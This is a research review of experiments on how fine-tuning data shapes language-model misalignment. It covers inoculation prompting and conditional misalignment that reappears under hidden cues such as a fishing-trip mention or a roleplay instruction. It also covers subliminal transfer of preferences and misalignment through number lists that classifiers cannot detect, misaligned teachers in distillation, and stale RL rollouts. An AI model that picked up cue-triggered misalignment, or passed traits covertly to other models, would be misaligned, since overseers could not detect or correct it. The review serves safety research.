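*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the meaning does matter. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a special mode in which AI systems may behave badly. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice, with a system prompt that named this mode. When tested without that prompt, the model had a misalignment rate of 21% on questions similar to the fine-tuning data and 17% on other tests. For a model fine-tuned with the same system prompt but not trained on the documents, the rates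 were 49% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better than the documents on similar questions and about as well on the other tests.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

A model can pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its training data, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers on the standard test, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Another GPT-4o model was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. Less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned on the standard test, compared with 25.0% when it was told in the system prompt to format its answers as Python code.

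Inoculation can leave such cues behind too. In one test, the training data included 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those examples. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but close to 100% of the time with it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behavior back at substantial rates. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that revive suppressed behavior more strongly are closer to the training instruction in the model's internal activations, and a prompt with the opposite meaning can still share most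 of the instruction's words.

### Wrong trivia answers from two models

The inoculation tests above used borrowed answers. To find out whether a model's own bad answers do less harm, Dubiński and colleagues kept the questions and the instruction the same and changed only who wrote the answers:

1. They instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and to handle everything else truthfully.
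2. They discarded refusals, correct answers and answers that hinted they were wrong. They also discarded every answer containing a word that starts with "a".
3. They kept the 6,000 questions for which both models had a usable answer, and fine-tuned each model on its own answers and, separately, on the other's. The instruction stayed in the training prompts.
4. They tested each trained model on the eight standard questions, with the training instruction, with similar and opposite instructions, and with none.

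When prompted with the instruction used in training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. When prompted with instructions of similar or opposite meaning, it gave no misaligned answers after training on its own answers, but gave some after training on Qwen's.

Dubiński and colleagues call the first kind of data on-policy, but the model wrote all of it before training began. This report defines such data as stale, so they compare the model's own stale answers with another model's answers. Each GPT-4.1 result comes from a single training run.

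The experiment needs something like the filter on words starting with "a" because, as the section on teaching new tasks showed, the updates from a model's own unfiltered answers average out to zero. GPT-4.1 already gives wrong trivia answers when told to, so training on those answers would barely change it, and a low misalignment rate afterwards would mean little. Removing some of the answers by a rule unrelated to whether they are true gives the model something to learn.

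Other filters and another model gave mixed results. The table shows misalignment rates with the training instruction. For the last two rows, Dubiński and colleagues used a longer instruction that presented the wrong answers as a game.

| Model trained | Answers kept | Own answers | Other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No word starting with "a" | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | No word starting with "a" | about 12% | about 12% |
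| Qwen3-32B | At least 12 words, without "was" | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | At most 8 words, none starting with "s" | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | At most 8 words, none starting with "s" | 15.1% | 16.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited greatly from training on its own answers, while Qwen3-32B benefited with only one of the three filters. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that a model's own data is not reliable protection.

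The filters may explain part of Qwen's results. If a filter keeps a share α of a model's answers, the kept answers have a KL divergence of −log α from the model's usual ones, as with *ThinkSafe*'s safe answers. The filter on words starting with "a" passed 22% of Qwen's answers, and the filter on "was" passed 45%. If the pass rate is the same for every question, the divergences are about 1.51 and 0.80. Qwen's "own" data was therefore less typical of Qwen in the "a" test, where it didn't help.

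Dubiński and colleagues explain this differently, saying that the filter on "was" made GPT-4.1's answers more foreign to Qwen. But the misalignment rate with GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed (from about 12% to 11.5%), while the rate with Qwen's own answers fell from about 12% to 2.3%. The filtered dataset was also smaller, with 4,400 questions, and had longer answers, so the filter may not be the only cause.

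### Why the author might matter

The paper's explanation is that if a model already gives wrong answers whenever the instruction tells it to, the instruction fully accounts for those answers, and training on them has little left to change. Another model's answers are wrong in a different way and in different words, which the instruction doesn't account for. Training on them has to change the model more, and some of that change may affect its behavior elsewhere.

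This doesn't explain why the extra change should make the model misaligned rather than just make it write more like Qwen. The two models also gave different kinds of false answers. In one example, GPT-4.1 dated the start of the Korean War to 1776, and Qwen dated it to 1953, the year the fighting ended. Qwen's answer is a plausible mistake, so it is a poorer match for an instruction to be obviously wrong. If many of Qwen's answers were like this, GPT-4.1 may have learned something closer to deception from them than from its own absurd answers.

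A further experiment replaced the two authors with five levels of distance from the student model's own writing. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote wrong answers to 5,062 trivia questions. For each question, Dubiński and colleagues ranked the five answers by how probable they were under the untrained student, using negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable answers. The first dataset contained the most probable answer to every question, the second the next most probable, and so on. Most answers in the first dataset came from the student itself or similar models.

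For DeepSeek-V3.1, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.53 at the first level and 1.60 at the fourth. If these are averages per token, the typical token had a probability of about 59% at the first level and 20% at the fourth. After training with the instruction, DeepSeek's misalignment rate under that instruction rose from 0.2% at the first level to 8.7% at the fourth, then fell to 7.4% at the fifth. Qwen's rose from 2.7% at the first level to 15.8% at the fourth. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

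So Qwen can also do well with data close to its own writing, and an answer's probability under the student seems to predict the harm better than which model wrote it. This probability made no such difference when the training prompts left out the instruction. DeepSeek's rate was then 17.9–24.9%, falling slightly as the answers became less probable.

Smaller or less similar models also wrote more of the answers in the last levels, so the kind of falsehood may have changed along with the distance. The paper describes its measure ambiguously, as both misalignment and the share of coherent answers that were "obviously wrong", so these rates may not be comparable with those from the other trivia tests.

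### Bad advice, with and without a reason for it

A more realistic test used about 5,000 computer security questions with harmful answers. In one version of the data, the user gives a legitimate reason for wanting bad advice, such as showing it to participants in a training workshop. In the other, the user just asks the question and gets bad advice. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each wrote a set of answers, and each was trained on both sets.

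Dubiński and colleagues then asked the eight standard questions, first without a trigger and then with one. The trigger was a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a security class and that the answer would not intentionally contain insecure advice. The table gives misalignment rates without and with the trigger, averaged over three training runs.

| Model trained | User's request in training | Other model's answers | Own answers |
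|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Gives a reason for bad advice | 0% / 11.6% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Plain question | 56.3% / 67.8% | 76.8% / 65.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Gives a reason for bad advice | 0.4% / 3.3% | 0.1% / 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain question | 51.4% / 57.8% | 46.4% / 45.6% |

When the request gave a reason, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers caused no misalignment, even with the trigger. After training on Qwen's answers, GPT-4.1 passed the standard test perfectly but gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of questions with the trigger.

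For plain questions, the standard test gave the opposite result. GPT-4.1 became more misaligned after training on its own answers (76.8%) than on Qwen's (56.3%). One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 wrote more damaging advice. When Qwen was the student, GPT-4.1's answers also caused more misalignment (51.4%) than Qwen's own (46.4%).

Knowing which model wrote an answer is also a poor guide to how likely the model being trained is to give that answer to a particular prompt. Suppose a model gives bad advice 90% of the time when the user asks for a bad example and 0.1% of the time when the user asks a plain question. The negative log-likelihood of giving bad advice is then 0.11 in the first case and 6.91 in the second. Training that pairs the same bad advice with the plain question teaches the model to do something it would almost never have done, even if the model wrote the advice itself.

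The researchers got similar results when they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using Claude as the source of the borrowed answers. When users gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code, GPT-4.1's misalignment rate with a matching trigger was 8.0% after training on Claude's code and 0% after training on its own. The rates were 7.3% and 0.05% when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different method of collecting GPT-4.1's code. Without the educational reason, the rates in the standard test were 57.7% with Claude's code and 28.7% with GPT-4.1's own, and 35.8% and 26.2% in the repetition. A model's own flawed data can therefore do either less or more harm than borrowed data, but it caused a lot of misalignment in every test where the prompt gave no reason for the flaw.

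### Adding the reasoning to the training data

A reasoning trace might make a bad answer easier to explain, because it can state that the user wants a false answer before giving one. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen3-32B's wrong trivia answers, either with their reasoning traces or alone. Under the training instruction, the misalignment rate was 3.1% with the traces and 6.3% without them.

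Both rates are far below the 18.4% from the earlier trivia test, in which Qwen answered without reasoning. Most of that improvement therefore came from something other than the traces, perhaps the answers themselves. The new answers had to be at least 20 words long, while the earlier ones were limited to 8.

In the reverse experiment, Qwen3-32B had a misalignment rate of 17.0% after training on DeepSeek's answers with reasoning traces, compared with 16.1% after training on the earlier answers without reasoning, so the traces evidently did not reduce its misalignment.

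### When the model has to find the bad behavior itself

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model bad answers to copy. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a bad answer before training can reward it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested whether earlier safety training protects the model in this setting.

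The researchers trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO and simulated users. Half the users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drinking to cope with work, and tended to rate answers higher for it. The other half were open to better advice. Each model wrote five answers to each of 600 prompts. Another language model scored the answers for harmful encouragement, and the researchers measured how much more of it the first group received than the second.

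In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models with only pretraining became much more harmful than chat models of the same size. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training acts as a buffer, because a model that rarely writes harmful answers gives RL little to reinforce. Five answers to each of the 300 prompts from the first group make 1,500 answers. A model that encourages harm 10% of the time would be expected to do so in about 150 of them, compared with one or two for a model that does so 0.1% of the time.

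The buffer sometimes failed. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no harmful preference at the start or through the first half of training, then became more harmful than the two smaller Qwen models. Larger models were safer in the therapy setting, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. But larger models became more harmful when an ordinary chatbot gave advice (a correlation of 0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation in that setting.

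Eshuijs and colleagues also say that off-policy training bypasses the buffer. This is plausible, since borrowed data can contain harmful answers that the model would never write, but their experiments didn't include off-policy training. Sampling from the current model doesn't guarantee the protection either. An earlier study that they build on collected 160 answers per round from the model in training and used the 10 highest-scoring as good examples. One harmful answer is 0.6% of the 160, but if it scores in the top 10, it becomes 10% of the good examples.

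## Traits passed on through harmless-looking outputs

In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through training data that looks harmless even to a careful reader. In the emergent misalignment experiments, by contrast, such a reader could have found the insecure code or the bad advice. For example, a teacher model that loves owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They also passed on misalignment this way, through numbers, code and worked reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

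### The number-list experiment

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download. Their procedure follows the original:

1. Give a model a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers.
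3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on these answers, without the prompt about the animal. This is the student.
5. Fine-tune another copy on lists that the model wrote without the animal prompt. This is the control.
6. Ask both copies for their favorite animal.

The effect can be large. In a similar experiment, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, raised the rate at which Qwen2.5 7B named cats from 2.0% to 67.7%. When van der Weijden and colleagues used politicians instead of animals, the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers and the student in about 78%. Yet a simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's lists from the control's scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

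Training on numbers also made the student decline fewer questions about politicians. Qwen before training and the control each declined 20–25% of them. The trait itself may simply explain the drop, since a model that strongly favors one politician can answer with that preference.

The effect is far from universal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the matching lists. Chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

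### The theorem for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer should be expected when the teacher and student start from the same parameters. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give equations from which a short version follows. Let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that says how much each output changes when each parameter changes, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student's parameters by

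η JᵀJΔ.

The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at a right angle to it. If Δ was one small training step toward the trait, the student's step also brings the student closer to the trait or leaves it where it was. The argument holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait.

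A one-layer model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can serve as an example. The teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1). The input (1, 0) represents the question about owls, and a higher output means a stronger preference for owls. Training on that question moves the teacher's weights to (2, 1). The student then takes one training step, with learning rate η = 0.1, on one unrelated input.

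| Unrelated input | Teacher's output | Student's output | Student's new weights | Student's new output on owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | (1.1, 1.2) | 1.1 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 1 | (1.1, 0.8) | 1.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.0 |

The student's preference for owls increases whenever the teacher's output differs from the student's, whether higher or lower, and does not change when the two outputs match.

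If the student instead starts at (1, 2), its output on owls is still 1. On the input (1, 2), its output is 5 and the teacher's is 4, so its weights move to (0.9, 1.8) and its output on owls falls. Most of the gap between the two outputs came from the different starting weights rather than from the teacher's preference for owls. With enough varied inputs, this student would still reach the teacher's weights, because only one pair of weights gives the same outputs everywhere. A large network can produce much the same text with many different parameter settings, so training on the teacher's text doesn't guarantee that it will reach the teacher's weights.

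The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over many steps, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. The teacher and student started from the same random weights. The teacher learned to recognize digits, but its training ignored three extra outputs. The student was trained only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it then recognized 55.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

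At 78% of the steps, the student's update pointed slightly toward better digit recognition. The average cosine was only 0.0075, but this overlap was enough to raise the student's accuracy. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength that faded during training, only cut accuracy to 49.0%.

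The guarantee can also have little practical effect. In Zhang and Chen (2026), *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student was trained only on the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. With a narrow ordinary network, the student confused the two about 41% as often as the teacher did, while with two convolutional networks it picked up almost none of the confusion. In these networks, the change behind the trait barely affected the digit outputs, so JΔ was close to zero in the directions relevant to the trait.

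### Close data that carry more of the trait

If traits transfer more easily between models with the same starting point, data from a near copy of the student may be more dangerous than data from an unrelated model. The first language-model experiments fit this. When Blank and colleagues trained other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the 7B model's cat lists, how often they named cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 points, compared with +65.7 points for the 7B model itself. In tests between Qwen and OLMo, no preference rose by more than 1.3 points.

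This is evidence against the rule that data closer to the student are safer. In the trivia experiments of the previous section, wrong answers did less harm when they were more probable under the student. Number lists from a biased teacher are also quite probable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that their average negative log-likelihood was 0.52 under Qwen's default prompt and 0.41 under the teacher's own prompt. If these are averages per token, the typical token has a probability of about 60% and 66% respectively. A developer who screened data by closeness to the student would probably let these lists through.

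Closeness between teacher and student seems to help the student pick up whatever set the teacher apart, good or bad. It does no harm by itself, since the control's lists come from the same model and pass on no preference. Hu and colleagues point out that training on a prompted teacher's answers is context distillation, in which a model learns to behave without a prompt as it did with one. *ThinkSafe* taught refusals in the same way. The number lists, like *ThinkSafe*'s training answers, are stale data because the student's own starting weights produced them.

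### A direction in the activations

The theorem shows that transfer can happen but not what the student learns. Blank and colleagues argue that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. They computed the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the trait prompt, and the student's as the average difference between its activations before and after training. The two vectors pointed in similar directions.

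They then removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the lists, and students picked up almost none of the preference. When they undid the student's shift along its own vector, more than half of the preference disappeared. So one direction explains much, but not all, of the effect. Traits that steering could not induce, such as a love of raccoons, did not pass to students either.

On this account, the vector has a meaningful effect (more talk of cats) and an arbitrary one (slightly different numbers). Filtering removes the meaningful effect from the data, but the student can rebuild the vector from the arbitrary one. The arbitrary effects differ between models, which would explain why a student built on a different model doesn't pick up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this by showing that transfer became stronger after adding random noise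 to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student.

A model can also acquire a trait without a teacher, through the choice of what to leave out of the loss. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers and excluded chosen ones from the loss. This changed a model's favorite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe.

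Blank and colleagues also made the stronger claims that subliminal learning in language models requires low-rank training and an adaptive optimizer. Low-rank training here means LoRA, whose rank sets the number of added parameters. An adaptive optimizer such as Adam scales each parameter's step separately, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all parameters. In three models, full fine-tuning did not pass on the preference. SGD did not pass it on either, even when it reached a similar training loss. Blank and colleagues think a few parameters with very large gradients drown out the weak signal unless Adam shrinks their steps.

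In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning. With LoRA, transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles). Transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, 13.0% under an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. The rate without training was 8.9%.

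### Transfer between different models

In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer without any of these supposed requirements (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). They used Pythia and OLMo models, which come in versions that differ only in their random initial weights or their pretraining data (the order of the data for Pythia, the data itself for OLMo). The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The second number is the median gain among only those students, in percentage points, so it overstates the typical gain.

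| Teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% / 35.3 | 86% / 9.6 |
| Initial weights, not data | 47% / 6.0 | 37% / 2.1 |
| Data, not initial weights | 16% / 1.9 | 48% / 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% / 0.8 | 37% / 2.5 |

Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo in 14% of runs. All of these shares were well above chance. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full fine-tuning and plain SGD, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs.

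These results are consistent with the theorem, which says that a shared start is sufficient for a push toward the teacher, not that it is necessary. The first row of the table matches the theorem's condition, since teacher and student are the same model at the beginning of fine-tuning, and it shows by far the largest gains. The study does refute the general claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA, Adam or a common starting model.

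Several differences in setup might explain why others saw nothing:

- **Models.** Most of Tang and colleagues' work used a 160-million-parameter Pythia with no chat training, while Blank and colleagues used chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for their tests of full fine-tuning.
- **Measurement.** They recorded the probability of the animal's name, which can reveal a shift of one or two points. Counting one-word answers can easily miss that.
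- **Length of training.** The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their language ability. OLMo's ability barely changed.
- **The signal.** Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number came first in a list. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

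The learning rate may matter too. According to Tang and colleagues, Nief and colleagues also got SGD to work after tuning the learning rate, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result.

A dataset can carry a trait even if a student trained on it doesn't pick the trait up. Hu and colleagues built a method that searches for the system prompt under which a dataset is most probable. On Qwen's number lists, it found a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also worked on some datasets that hadn't passed the trait on to students. Some of those students picked up the trait when the researchers changed the training, either by adding tokens to the student's system prompt or by updating only its token vectors. Such a search may be a better check for developers than training one student and asking about its favorite animal.

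### A misaligned teacher and three training methods

Animal preferences are a convenient test but not a safety constraint. Askin and colleagues studied misalignment instead, and varied the training method. They made a teacher by fine-tuning a chat model on one kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice. The student was the original model, trained on harmless prompts in one of three ways, each with the same number of updates and its own tuned learning rate. Another model first removed any misaligned answers from the text the teacher wrote.

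The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then gave misaligned answers on medical and sports questions. The rate was 6.7% before training and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Method | Answers written by | What the teacher provides | General prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | Text only | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | Text and all token probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
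| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities of the student's tokens | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT when the prompts were general and about as much when they were math problems, even though the student never saw any text written by the teacher. To test whether this happened only because the teacher was rewarding the student's own rare bad answers, Askin and colleagues removed those answers before each update. This discarded 15–20% of the samples, but the student ended up just as misaligned.

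The comparison shows that fresh text offers little protection when a misaligned model grades it. It doesn't show that fresh text is more dangerous than the teacher's text, because the training methods also differ. SFT trains on one sampled token at a time, while distillation uses the teacher's probabilities, and the two kinds of distillation use opposite directions of KL divergence.

Some of the transfer with general prompts may not be subliminal, since the filter could miss slightly bad advice. Math leaves less room for such advice, and transfer was much weaker with math prompts despite over six times as many examples. A separate test of off-policy distillation used the math benchmark's own correct solutions as training text. No misaligned model had written them, but the student still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

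Tang and colleagues also found on-policy transfer of animal preferences in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Teachers built from the student's own base model had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason for the transfer is that the teacher's probabilities include those for the animal's name, even when the name never appears in the text. When training used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one.

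In distillation, one model can also write the text while another grades it. Askin and colleagues tested this with two misaligned versions of Qwen3 14B, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad sports summaries. With the medical model as grader, the student's average misalignment was 52.8% on the medical model's text and 51.7% on the sports model's. With the sports model as grader, the averages were 12.8% and 16.4%, respectively. Changing the grader shifted misalignment by at least 35 points, compared with at most four for changing the writer.

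Aligned teachers had the opposite effect, returning misaligned students to nearly their original level of alignment with all three training methods. Distillation from an aligned teacher could realign a student even when the training data consisted of the kind of bad answers that had misaligned it.

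## Reusing old attempts and stored safety examples in language models

Developers also reuse old data on purpose. In RL, reusing attempts from an earlier version of the model saves time and computing power but can destabilize training. In fine-tuning, developers mix stored safety examples into the data for a new task so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests, which usually makes the trained model safer.

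### Why rollouts go stale

In asynchronous training, one group of processors generates answers with a copy of the model while another group updates the model itself, so training doesn't have to wait for the longest answers in each batch. The copy receives new parameters only occasionally, so the model may have changed many times before it trains on a given answer.

Another reason to reuse rollouts is that they can take a lot of resources to generate. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to use a search engine. A batch of 128 questions, with eight attempts each and up to five searches per attempt, can require over 5,000 searches. An on-policy algorithm uses the results for one update and then discards them.

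### What an importance weight corrects

Old answers come from the wrong distribution, and importance weights correct for this. If μ is the older policy that wrote an answer y and π is the current policy, the weight is

ρ(y) = π(y) / μ(y).

An answer that the old policy gave 20% of the time and the current one gives 10% of the time therefore counts half. For any quantity f, such as the change that each answer would make to the model,

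Σ μ(y) ρ(y) f(y) = Σ π(y) f(y),

so the weighted average over old answers equals the plain average over fresh ones, provided that the old policy could have written every answer the current one might give.

This is correct on average but becomes unreliable for long answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of the tokens' ratios. A 500-token answer gets a weight of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, if the current policy makes every token 1% more likely, and about 0.007 if it makes every token 1% less likely. The first answer counts about 22,000 times as much as the second, so a few answers can dominate the update.

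Ma and colleagues use a standard formula for how many fresh answers n weighted old ones are worth:

n / (1 + Var ρ) ≤ n · e^(−KL(π‖μ)).

If the two policies differ by an average KL divergence of 0.01 per token, the total over a 500-token answer is 5, and 1,000 old answers are worth at most seven fresh ones.

Trainers therefore usually weight each token separately and limit the effect of extreme weights. PPO and GRPO do this by clipping. For a token with ratio ρ in an answer with advantage A, they maximize

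min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end. With ε = 0.2, training stops raising a token in a good answer once the token is 20% more likely than it was under the old policy. It stops lowering a token in a bad answer once the token is 20% less likely. Another option is to truncate the weights, for example by capping them at 2. Both methods make training steadier but leave part of the mismatch uncorrected.

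Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *COPC* that even a perfect weight for each token would not be enough, because a token's advantage depends on how the answer continued, and the old policy wrote the continuation. Suppose a stored attempt opens with a good method and then fails because the old policy made an algebra mistake. The current policy might finish the same solution correctly, but the stored attempt still counts against the opening. COPC therefore also reweights the later steps when it estimates each token's advantage.

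### How much lag can training tolerate?

In March 2026, Xu, Su and colleagues tested the effect of lag directly in *GAC*. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on math problems with GRPO, using answers that lagged behind the model by 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates, and kept all other settings the same. Training was stable without a lag, but collapsed at about step 220 with a lag of 8, about step 150 with 16, and about step 130 with 32. In each collapse, reward and accuracy fell abruptly and never recovered. These lags are much longer than those in Meituan's records, where rollouts up to three versions old were about as good as fresh ones.

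Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to repeated steps along the same line. Consecutive gradients (the directions in which training moves the parameters) are nearly at right angles when the answers are fresh, but they overlap when the answers are stale, so errors accumulate and the model overshoots. The overlap rose well before the collapse, at about step 180 for a lag of 8 and as early as step 80 for a lag of 16.

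Their remedy, GAC, compares each gradient with the previous one. It shrinks the shared part if the overlap is moderate and skips the update if the overlap is large. The table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks, with a lag of 16 for the stale answers.

| Model | Fresh answers, GRPO | Stale answers, GRPO | Stale answers, GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
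| Qwen3 4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

GAC recovered almost all of the lost accuracy without fresher data, so stale answers don't have to ruin training if the algorithm limits their effect. COPC still outperformed other asynchronous methods at a lag of 64 updates, both on search tasks and on math problems where the model can use tools. Most of the competing methods collapsed late in training on the search tasks.

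### Replaying old successes

Asynchronous training saves time, but some of the answers it uses are stale. Replay trains the model on old answers again so that it might learn more from them, as replay buffers do for simulated agents.

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 math model with RL, had the trained model write 64 answers to each question, and stored the correct ones. They then restarted training from the original model, combining 16 new answers to each question with two stored ones. The new run matched the first run's best score on the math competition AIME 2024 after 135 steps instead of 380. Its best score was 39.9%, compared with 38.2% without replay. On AMC 2023, another math competition, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.2%. Adding stored wrong answers brought no further benefit.

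The stored answers came from a policy that had already finished training, so they were probably better than anything the restarted model could write at first. In that respect they are more like answers from a stronger teacher than outdated answers from an older copy of the model, so the result doesn't show that training on outdated answers is harmless.

Old attempts from the same run are harder to use. Ma and colleagues replayed attempts with the largest rewards or penalties more often, which is a standard method for simulated agents. In seven main comparisons on search, math, puzzle and image tasks, the best score with this replay was always lower than with on-policy training. They then multiplied each attempt's priority by e^(−age/τ), usually with τ = 500, which halves the priority about every 347 updates. With this change, the best score was higher than with on-policy training in all seven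 comparisons. On the search task, the success rate was 50.8% with on-policy training, 33.6% with the original replay and 74.2% when older attempts lost priority.

The gain over on-policy training may partly come from extra training, since replay added two updates for every batch of new attempts. The two kinds of replay differ only in how they treat age, so comparing them is a better test of the effect of old data. The best rate of decay depends on the task. In a box-pushing puzzle, the best score was 2.30 with τ = 500 but −0.90 with τ = 1,500, about as bad as with no decay. In a grid navigation task, τ = 1,000 worked best.

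A simpler rule is to delete rollouts past a certain age. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 10 steps. Each batch kept all its fresh rollouts and added half as many old ones. Average math accuracy rose by 0.6 points for the two smaller Qwen3 models and by 1.7 points for the 4B model, although the 4B results varied by more than 1.7 points between runs. When they drew the whole batch from a common pool of old and fresh rollouts, the 4B model did worse than with GRPO alone. The age limit serves roughly the same purpose as refreshing the answers each epoch in fine-tuning.

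### Setup errors that look like the effect of old data

Some of the apparent harm from stale data may come from bugs. In October 2026, Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, described a comparison between a new method called SAN, which doesn't need the old policy's probabilities, and two standard corrections. SAN came out ahead at first. A line-by-line review of the code and logs then turned up four problems:

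1. The clipped runs calculated each ratio from probabilities that the current model had just recomputed, not from those of the older copy that wrote the answers. Every ratio was exactly 1, so clipping never took effect.
2. Three runs with truncated weights should have seen the data in three different orders, but all three used the same order.
3. A replay queue supplied the same 48 answers for the first 33 of 100 updates, while the log showed the intended data age at every step.
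4. Two variants of SAN used a loss that didn't match its written description.

The first problem alone could have been mistaken for evidence that old data is dangerous. When the copy of the model that wrote the answers received new parameters only every 96 updates, runs with inactive clipping peaked at 73–74% on the school math benchmark GSM8K and ended between 10% and 28%. Runs with working truncated weights ended between 76% and 79%, about level with SAN. Repairing the replay queue raised the final reward with truncated weights from about 0 to 0.70. SAN still led by 7 to 10 points in one of the two training systems, so the errors didn't fully explain its advantage.

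Xu and colleagues' formula for GRPO uses the probabilities from the policy that generated the answers. If their code follows this formula, inactive clipping didn't cause the collapses in their lag test.

### What old rollouts do to safety constraints

These studies measure math scores, success on search and puzzle tasks, and training collapse, but not how refusals, reward hacking or other behavioral constraints vary with the age of the data.

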